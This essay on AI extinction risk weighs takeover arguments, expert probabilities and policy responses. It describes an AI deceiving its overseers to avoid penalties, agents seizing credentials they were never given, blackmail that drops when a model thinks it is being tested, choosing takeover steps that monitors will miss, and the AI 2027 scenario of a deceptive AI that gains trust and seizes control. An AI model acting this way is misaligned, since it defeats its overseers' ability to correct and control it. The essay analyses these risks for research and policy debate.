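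Developers could therefore make early warnings more likely by replacing models often, provided that each new model did not share the old one's goals. If it did, the old model could wait for its successor to act. Current agents show little sign of waiting like this, but they could start to if developers keep penalizing the misconduct they can see, because a system that waits would escape the penalty.

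A warning is useful only if people act on it, and competition may stop them. The AI Futures Project has run war games in which players act as AI systems, company heads and governments. The commenter from the group reports that in several games, the players acting as AIs told their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation without slowing down, and the chief executives overruled them because competitors would get ahead. War games are weak evidence of what real executives would do, but real companies already face the competitive pressure that the games simulate.

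### Christiano's change of mind

For years Christiano was the leading gradualist among people who took extinction risk seriously. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people could make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published a much more worried assessment. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* describes a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these figures subjective.

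One of his reasons was how quickly AI could improve. He thinks AI could take over all AI research within several months to several years. The next six months might then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His other reason was that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He considered the recent incidents evidence that this risk was more than theoretical.

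Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. This is close to what Yudkowsky has argued for years. But Christiano still thinks developers can greatly reduce the risk by improving safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down when necessary. His change of mind most weakens the hope that gradual progress will leave plenty of time. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's claim that research on weaker AI cannot help enough.

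Christiano serves on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, which welcomed him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A commenter on his statement quotes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release. Another points out that most of the extinction risk would come from training a model and using it inside the company, which can happen before any release.

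### Slow adoption and limited power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have much more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Hospitals, banks and power companies have further reasons for caution, including safety regulations.

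Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, mainly because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. AI can increase the power of the people who supervise it in the same way. They doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people with good tools at predicting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because luck and human resistance limit how well any intelligence can do either.

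They therefore expect people to keep control through methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. An AI would have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it an important one. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can address with better tests and monitoring.

Such controls do not have to be perfect. If a takeover requires 20 separate steps and monitors have a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all 20 is just over 1% (0.8²⁰). But the calculation assumes that the AI cannot tell which steps the monitors will miss. If it can, it may choose 20 steps that the monitors will miss.

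In a comment on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, one reader argues that the world will be very different if AI about as capable as people exists for several years before far more capable AI does. The earlier systems could guard computers, monitor their successors and do safety research. Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would protect people from other AI systems for long. In *Irretrievability*, he argues that several superintelligences that do not care about people could reach an agreement among themselves that leaves people out.

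The argument that adoption will be slow applies better to hospitals than to AI companies, which can use a new model on the day it is ready. METR has found that this already speeds up their research. An AI company could therefore be running many highly capable agents on its own computers while most factories still worked in the old way. Individuals can also adopt AI quickly. Collier notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, less than three years after its launch.

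An AI could also gain power without anyone granting it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained credentials that nobody had given them. Adler quotes Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and is sceptical of catastrophic risk, as agreeing "100 percent" that an AI system will probably escape from a laboratory at some point and spread across the internet. Adler adds that Lee doubts such an AI could do enough damage to cause extinction. An escaped AI would still need money, computers and people or machines to act for it, and everyone it dealt with could become suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not provide these things automatically, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding ways to get them.

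## Extinction: whether loss of control would kill everyone

An AI that nobody could correct or switch off might still leave people alive, so premise 5 needs its own argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that premise about as firmly as the others. The reviewer in *Book Review* stresses that they mean "everyone dies" literally, and would say "everyone probably dies" but otherwise accepts their thesis. Some researchers who take the risk of an AI takeover very seriously think it more likely than not that some people would survive one.

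### Why an indifferent machine might kill

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to hate people. According to AI Frontiers, they compare humanity's prospects with those of orangutans. Most humans would like orangutans to thrive, but humans destroy the orangutans' forests anyway because they want the land.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives reasons to expect that everyone would die. He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls calculating years earlier that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. But by that figure all life on Earth stores only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass, so an AI would gain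 very little by using people as raw material. Soares replies that an indifferent AI needs only a small gain, because it can take the biosphere and the Sun's energy as well.

An AI's industry could kill people as a side effect. In Soares's example, an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and the Earth freezes. Waste heat could kill people sooner. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at the human level and doubled its power use every year, it would reach 120,000 terawatts in under 13 years. If the power came from fusion, or from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth, the planet would then have to give off twice as much heat as it does now. The heat a body radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by a factor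 of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C, which would kill almost everyone.

Soares also argues that people who built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of people than to make all its infrastructure safe against whatever they built next. But he and Yudkowsky believe that human governments could prevent the development of superintelligence by monitoring advanced chips. An AI with full control of the world could presumably do the same, so the threat of a rival gives it a stronger reason to kill people before its control is complete than afterward.

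### Two stories of extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate premise 5 with the story of Sable, an AI that becomes superintelligent only after it starts a pandemic. AI Frontiers notes that the story is meant to show that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" could beat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer its details as a forecast.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a longer scenario from the AI Futures Project. In its "race" ending, an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using an AI that shows signs of working against its makers. This AI designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor might be able to stage a coup at once, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful and wins the trust of officials. The United States and China build vast robot factories for an arms race. Their AIs then propose a peace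 deal in which a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both, but the deal is really a compromise between the two AIs' own goals.

For a while people live very well, with cures for most diseases and a generous income for everyone. In 2030 the factories run out of room, and Consensus-1 kills everyone to get the remaining land. It keeps scans of many of its victims' brains. It creates humanlike creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves, and they spend their days approving of its work.

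Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their best guess, but only one of many possible futures. They prepared it using about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. They also wrote a "slowdown" ending in which people stay in control. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on MIRI's website, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two.

A detailed story of extinction is less likely than it feels, because all of its steps have to come true, like the five premises. Extinction could still be much more likely than any one story, because it could happen in other ways. A story like *AI 2027* is useful mainly because readers can check it for a step that could not happen.

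Pinker thinks the race ending is absurd. He opens his November essay by quoting the extermination under the heading "Really? Really?", and stresses how odd it is that an AI would end poverty and then kill everyone for being in the way. The story explains the delay, since Consensus-1 becomes more certain of winning the longer it waits, but the killing is harder to explain. By then people have no power to resist, and Consensus-1 is about to spread through the solar system, where there is far more material than on Earth. It has a reason to kill them for their land only if it gives their lives practically no weight, so the ending depends on premise 3 as much as on any weapon.

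### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The review in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence able to carry out long-term plans, and with no particular wish for people to live happily, would mean "game over". A team at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested whether an AI could in fact kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

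Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilization as extinction. They examined how an AI might use nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate.

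They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

The team did consider disease a plausible extinction threat, although a high death rate alone would not cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

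Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. The team calculated that an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable with a smaller mass of these gases than the world's annual production of plastic. The AI would have to do this without international monitors stopping it.

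Vermeer writes that in any of these cases an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. He calls extinction immensely challenging but not impossible, and thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that could do all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

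The study is a useful correction to the assumption that a great catastrophe would automatically cause extinction. Its weak point as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is its requirement that the AI aim at extinction. Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for the three threats he examined, but not for an AI whose factories overheat the planet while it pursues some other goal.

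### Taking control before killing

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team looked at the wrong stage. It argues that an AI could take control first, and would not need to kill many people to do so. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

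This is a good reply to the claim that people are too numerous and scattered to all be killed, because isolated communities are much safer from a sudden attack than from a ruler with centuries to find them. But most Dutch people survived the occupation, so the example also shows that a conqueror may want the population alive. The Observatory still needs a reason why an AI in control would kill everyone, such as the ones Soares gives.

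The Observatory also objects that RAND had no grounds for assuming a superintelligence would use only three kinds of threat. One reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have given a concrete example of a fourth. Both have a point. Nobody can list everything a superintelligence might invent, but if unnamed inventions count as evidence of risk, no study could lower the estimate.

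### Dependence on human workers

An AI that killed everyone today would soon destroy itself. Power stations would stop within days or weeks, and nobody would replace broken chips. Making new chips takes mines, chemical plants, precision machines and thousands of specialist suppliers, nearly all of which rely on people.

An AI could easily obtain human labour at first. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that a huge population of AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous through the internet alone. AI Frontiers describes a chatbot, Truth Terminal, which asked its followers on X for money to hire a server and by September 2025 held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI with money can pay people to do physical work without telling them what the work is for. But it could not rely on hired workers to keep it running after humans were extinct.

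Robots could run an economy without people. In *AI 2027*, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a robot economy cut off from people would double in size in about a year. They point out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence about a whole economy, however, because cars are much simpler to make than everything a car factory depends on.

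If robot production doubled once a year from that point, the factories would add about 32 million robots by mid-2030, when people die in the story. That is roughly one for every hundred human workers. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume faster growth, because the robots can trade with the human economy, and they think the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks. The AI could also do without most of what people produce, such as restaurant meals and schooling, but 2030 still looks early for it to manage without people.

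An AI that depends on people therefore has a reason to wait, but this dependence stops protecting people once robots can maintain the machines that make robots. The dependence would also make the danger easier to see coming, since nobody can build a worldwide robot economy in secret. In *AI 2027*, that visibility makes no difference because people welcome the factories.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that an AI's plans would also depend on how markets, societies and ecosystems respond, which no intelligence can fully predict. This makes any long and intricate plan less likely to work, including the one in *AI 2027*. The argument is less reassuring about side effects, because humans have driven many species extinct without understanding the ecosystems they lived in. An AI would likewise not need to predict an economy in detail to wreck the climate that the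 economy depends on.

### Whether people could pay their way

Even if robots could do every job, people might still have something to sell. The standard economic argument for this is the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky explains the law of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania, which is slower at making both, needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they want, and Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

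The law shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land. If the land and energy needed to keep one person alive could run machines that do ten times as much work, an AI would gain more by taking that land and energy than by hiring the person, however low the wage. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived, though their work was often no longer worth the hay they ate. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about people.

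*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that trade helps people who already have some protection against having their resources seized. In its example, a far more productive AI would try to take a person's resources even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, unless it expected to lose more by trying. Today, courts and police provide that protection by enforcing property rights. If premise 4 is true, people can no longer enforce anything against the AI, so trade does little to save them.

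### The cost of keeping people alive

The better hope is that an AI could keep people alive while giving up very little. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap. He replies that expecting an AI to leave one is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money unless he wants to, and an AI would likewise need a reason to leave the gap.

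Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system will not protect people from a completely indifferent AI. But sparing them would take only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, which matters a great deal if the AI cares about people even slightly. Arnault might refuse a stranger's request for $77 and still spend far more on something he cared about very little.

Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He accepts that everyone would die if AIs held all power and had no motive to keep people alive. But he estimates that saving people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to save people. Training might have given it some concern for them,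 or it might expect a reward from others who care about them, such as an alien civilization.

A small motive to spare people would not always be enough to save them. An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month. Several AIs racing one another for territory might each be unable to risk the delay, and an AI might never get round to such a minor project. A slight concern for people also would not stop an AI from killing them if that was the safest way to take over. Greenblatt expects this to be more common among weaker AIs, because a more powerful one could take over without killing many people.

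Putting these together, he guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, and his figures depend heavily on the 85%. One reader of the post put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

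A billionth can also be a large amount. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and valued each extra one as much as the last, would save people only if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of all the paperclips it could ever make. Since the reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, that could mean giving up the paperclips it could make from whole galaxies. As in the clean-air example, the choice would be much easier if the AI valued each extra galaxy less than the one before.

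Nobody knows which kind of preference a superintelligence would acquire from training. Greenblatt's estimate is too uncertain to show that people would probably survive, but his argument is a good enough reason not to be nearly certain that they would die. Yudkowsky's confidence in premise 5 therefore depends on his view of premise 3, that training will leave an AI with no lasting concern for people at all.

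### Survival without control

Hinton's argument depends less on premise 5 than Yudkowsky's does, because Hinton often speaks of AI taking over rather than killing everyone. He compares humans to a three-year-old bribed with candy and to a baby with a superintelligent mother, both of whom survive. He thinks a superintelligence could get rid of people, but he does not claim it usually would.

Hinton's range of 10% to 20% could be the chance of a takeover or the chance of extinction. If it is the chance of a takeover, and a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction is 2.5% to 5%. If it is the chance of extinction, the chance of a takeover must be higher.

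Disempowered people might live in comfort, as they do for a time in *AI 2027*, or in something closer to a zoo. Either way, they would depend on the AI continuing to let them live, and they could not correct it if its goals changed or it made a mistake. If each year brought a one in a thousand chance of an event that killed everyone, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. People already face dangers of their own making, but they can still do something about them.

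Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to eventually share the universe with many other kinds of minds, but they expect that after a takeover, a superintelligence built with present methods would fill it with something worthless. That loss could occur even if a few billion people lived on under the AI's protection.

Greenblatt says that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, since both are terrible and even the survivors would lose control of the future. The difference still matters to people whose main concern is whether their families will live. It also matters for accuracy, because showing that an AI would take power isn't enough to show that everyone would die.

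## Probability: the numbers each side gives and the policies they support

Hinton and Yudkowsky describe the danger in similar terms but give it very different odds. Hinton usually says 10% to 20%, while Yudkowsky thinks everyone would almost certainly die if anyone built a superintelligence with present methods. They also want different government policies, and only part of that disagreement comes from their different odds.

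### Hinton's figures

Hinton has given several figures since 2023, and they describe different events. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he first put the chance of AI being catastrophic for humanity at about 10%, then raised it a year later. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2023 estimate of "between 10% and 50%" for AI destroying humanity.

In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After allowing for the opinions of everyone he knew, he considered 10% to 20% plausible. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the "more than 50 percent" remark but omits this explanation. The omission makes Hinton's view look closer to Yudkowsky's than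 it does in most of Hinton's public statements.

Hinton can reasonably allow for other people's views, since well-informed colleagues who disagree with him may have noticed something he missed. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and his colleagues typically say 5%. To arrive at 15%, he would have to weight his own estimate at about 22% and theirs at 78%. His public figure therefore partly summarizes what other experts think, and should not be counted as fully independent of their estimates.

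Hinton gave the range again on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, this time with a time limit. Currier (2024), in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, quotes The Guardian's report that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. In a 2025 interview that TechSpot covered, he gave the same range for AI taking over and called it "just a wild guess".

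In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and 1% would be silly, but nobody knew how to estimate it properly. The next month he again gave 10% to 20%, over the coming decades.

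The time span matters as much as the percentage. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but over ten years it is about 1% a year. Hinton's figure has hardly changed since 2024, but if he now means it to cover ten years rather than 30, he thinks the annual risk is about three times as high.

### Yudkowsky's near-certainty

Yudkowsky rarely attaches a number to his view. In a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that if people built a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, everyone on Earth would die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance. Hinton once described him as 99.999% confident. *If Anyone Builds It* denies this and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence", since it would leave humanity a one in 100,000 chance of surviving.

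Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, whereas Hinton's figure covers all outcomes, including one where nobody builds it. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 95% chance of extinction if people build it and a 50% chance that they do. His overall probability of extinction from superintelligence would then be about 48%. If Hinton's overall figure is 15% and he thinks there is a 75% chance that people build it, his conditional figure is 20%. Their estimates would still differ widely, but comparing 95% with 15% exaggerates the difference.

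The supplement gives a related reason for distrusting "p(doom)", AI researchers' usual name for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster. One person might give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If everyone assumes the first reason, high figures could discourage people from trying to prevent an avoidable disaster. The supplement therefore recommends giving several probabilities, each for a different response by society. It also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading these numbers like baseball cards.

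### Multiplying the five premises

If all five premises have the same probability, multiplying them gives these results.

| Probability of each premise | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

A person who gives each premise a probability of about 63% to 72% would arrive at Hinton's 10% to 20%, while a final figure of 95% requires about 99% for each. Hinton does not calculate his figure this way, and he is much surer of premise 1 than of premise 3, but the comparison shows how moderate doubts about each premise can add up to a large disagreement.

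Each probability in the product has to be the chance that a premise is true if the earlier ones are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build superintelligence, a 90% chance that they lose control of AI if they do, and a 10% chance that they lose control if they don't. The chance that they build superintelligence and lose control is 50% of 90%, or 45%. The overall chance of losing control is 50%, but using that figure instead of 90% gives 25%, which is too low because the overall figure includes worlds with only weak AI.

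Joe Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations tend to come out too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people forget to update their estimates for later steps after assuming that the earlier ones happened, are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same result. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of about 50%, which made Trump's chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and someone who had watched him survive the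 first four stages would have had good reason to give him more than 50% at the fifth.

The number of steps in an argument can also determine the answer. A cautious person who gives every premise 80% will put extinction at 33% if the argument has five premises, but at 11% if the same argument is split into ten. If the five premises are instead things that must go right for humanity to survive, the same person will put survival at 33% and extinction at 67%.

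Yudkowsky's complaint is a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying the probabilities of many premises, but it doesn't show that the true probability is high. One surprising election cannot show how often the method fails, and his own conclusion depends on every premise. Someone who supposes that premises 1 and 2 are true may still think that training has an even chance of producing a safe goal, and that doubt alone halves the result.

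### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The researcher Katja Grace has led the largest surveys of AI researchers' views, in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

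The same survey can sound alarming or comforting, depending on whether a headline reports that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk or that the median researcher sees a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. Many respondents also had both hopes and fears. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

The answers were not very consistent. Another version of the question asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. That is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet its median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many made up a number on the spot.

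Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports concerns that the survey leaned towards an alarmist view. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team invited took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method and says misunderstandings have led people to underrate it. A more basic objection to the questions about extinction is that skill at designing neural networks doesn't make someone good at predicting what societies will do with them.

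The 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers supports the same conclusion. Alexander reports that more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. He expects researchers to be more worried in newer surveys. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, none of these percentages measures the chance of extinction alone.

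In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly converged.

The superforecasters' record is normally a reason to trust them, but they underestimated the progress of AI, and by more than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems did it in 2025. This error weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimates where they relied on doubts about premise 1. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone,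 which no short-term forecast can test.

Individual estimates vary even more. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *If Anyone Builds It* collects the other figures in this table, most of which also come from AI safety researchers.

| Person | Year | Event | Probability |
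|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2023 | Her own death from AI before 2100 | About 20% |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period | 46% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | "Doom" | More than 80% |
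| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Everyone dies | About 50% |

One of Christiano's two answers is more than twice the other because they are about different events. Hendrycks said his figure had been about 20% two years earlier. The supplement presents the list as evidence of an emergency. The list does show that serious researchers are worried, but all the researchers quoted had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they are not a representative sample. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. A yes-or-no question also loses information, because two people who both give a 3% chance may answer differently.

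### Huang, Pinker and the bus

Jensen Huang criticized Hinton's estimate on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, he said it was not based on science or research, and that a figure does not become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. But not all of his predictions have been wrong, since he expected neural networks to succeed when most of his field did not.

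Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there has never been a superintelligence, so a forecast of extinction can't be checked against similar cases. Hinton largely concedes this when he calls his range a wild guess. But the lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small, because an estimate of 0.1% has no more data behind it.

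Steven Pinker doubts such forecasts on psychological grounds. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, so films and detailed stories about murderous machines could raise everyone's estimates without adding any evidence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he also argued that society has limited attention for imagined catastrophes, and that predictions of doom can make people fatalistic. The bias is a good reason not to treat the vividness of a scenario such as *AI 2027* as evidence, but it doesn't show that any of the five premises is wrong. It can also lower estimates, since people find it hard to take seriously something that has never happened.

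Hinton told the Guardian that he had no particular forecast in mind and only wanted people to take the danger seriously. Constantin reports that he compared the risk to that of a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board if they knew the odds. A passenger would make the same choice at 5% or 20%, so Hinton does not need a precise figure to recommend caution.

The comparison is a better reply to Huang's complaint about precision than to his complaint about evidence. A stranger's claim that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing deserves more weight if he has inspected the brakes. A passenger can also take another bus, but refusing AI may mean giving up cures that would come no other way, and one person cannot opt out of the risk while everyone else accepts it. Still, AI would also endanger people who don't benefit from it, which is a reason to demand more safety than a willing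 passenger would.

Huang is less relaxed about policy than his criticism suggests. In the same interview, he said AI companies that lack control of their systems should not release them.

### Independent testing and regulation

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he does not usually call for a shutdown. The difference depends largely on how much he and Yudkowsky expect milder measures to help. If testing and regulation could cut the risk from 15% to 5%, they would remove most of it, whereas cutting it from 95% to 90% would leave people almost as badly off as before.

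Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators who test AI models. Ma reports that he thought the leading companies' support for slowing down was better than nothing but not good enough. That month he had spoken at a closed briefing for senators, where a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to show that medicines are safe, was well received. He told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He also said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, because regulation isn't meant to stop people from developing AI or getting rich from it. He expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine.

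The comparison with medicines has two weaknesses. A pill doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it concluded that it was in a test. A drug company also cannot do much harm with a drug that it keeps in a warehouse, but an AI company can use a dangerous model on its own computers long before asking permission to sell it. Evaluators would therefore need access during training as well as before release. They would also need the power to refuse permission, so a regulator like the one for medicines could stop a company from going ahead.

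Hinton has supported stronger measures than the steering wheel comparison suggests. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A year later he signed a letter asking for an international body on AI containment. On *Newsnight* he argued that countries will eventually cooperate, though perhaps not in time, because they all have the same interest in stopping AI from replacing people. So his position is closer to Yudkowsky's on superintelligence than on AI in general, which Hinton would let companies keep developing under supervision.

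### An enforced halt

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and to track every advanced chip sold. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

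Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

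This is a proposal for states to enforce an international agreement, not a call for private violence or for one country to bomb on its own. But the ban would apply to countries that had never agreed to it. Several of the countries most able to build large data centres have nuclear weapons and might not accept a strike as law enforcement.

The risk of war worth accepting to halt AI development depends heavily on the odds of extinction. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If a halt cut the risk of extinction from 15% to 5%, it would save as many lives on average as would be lost to a 20% chance of such a war. If it cut the risk from 95% to 10%, it would save more lives on average than the war would kill, even if war were certain. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war follows from his confidence that AI will cause extinction. By the same calculation, if governments acted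 on his odds and Hinton's were right, they could cause an enormous disaster to prevent a less likely one.

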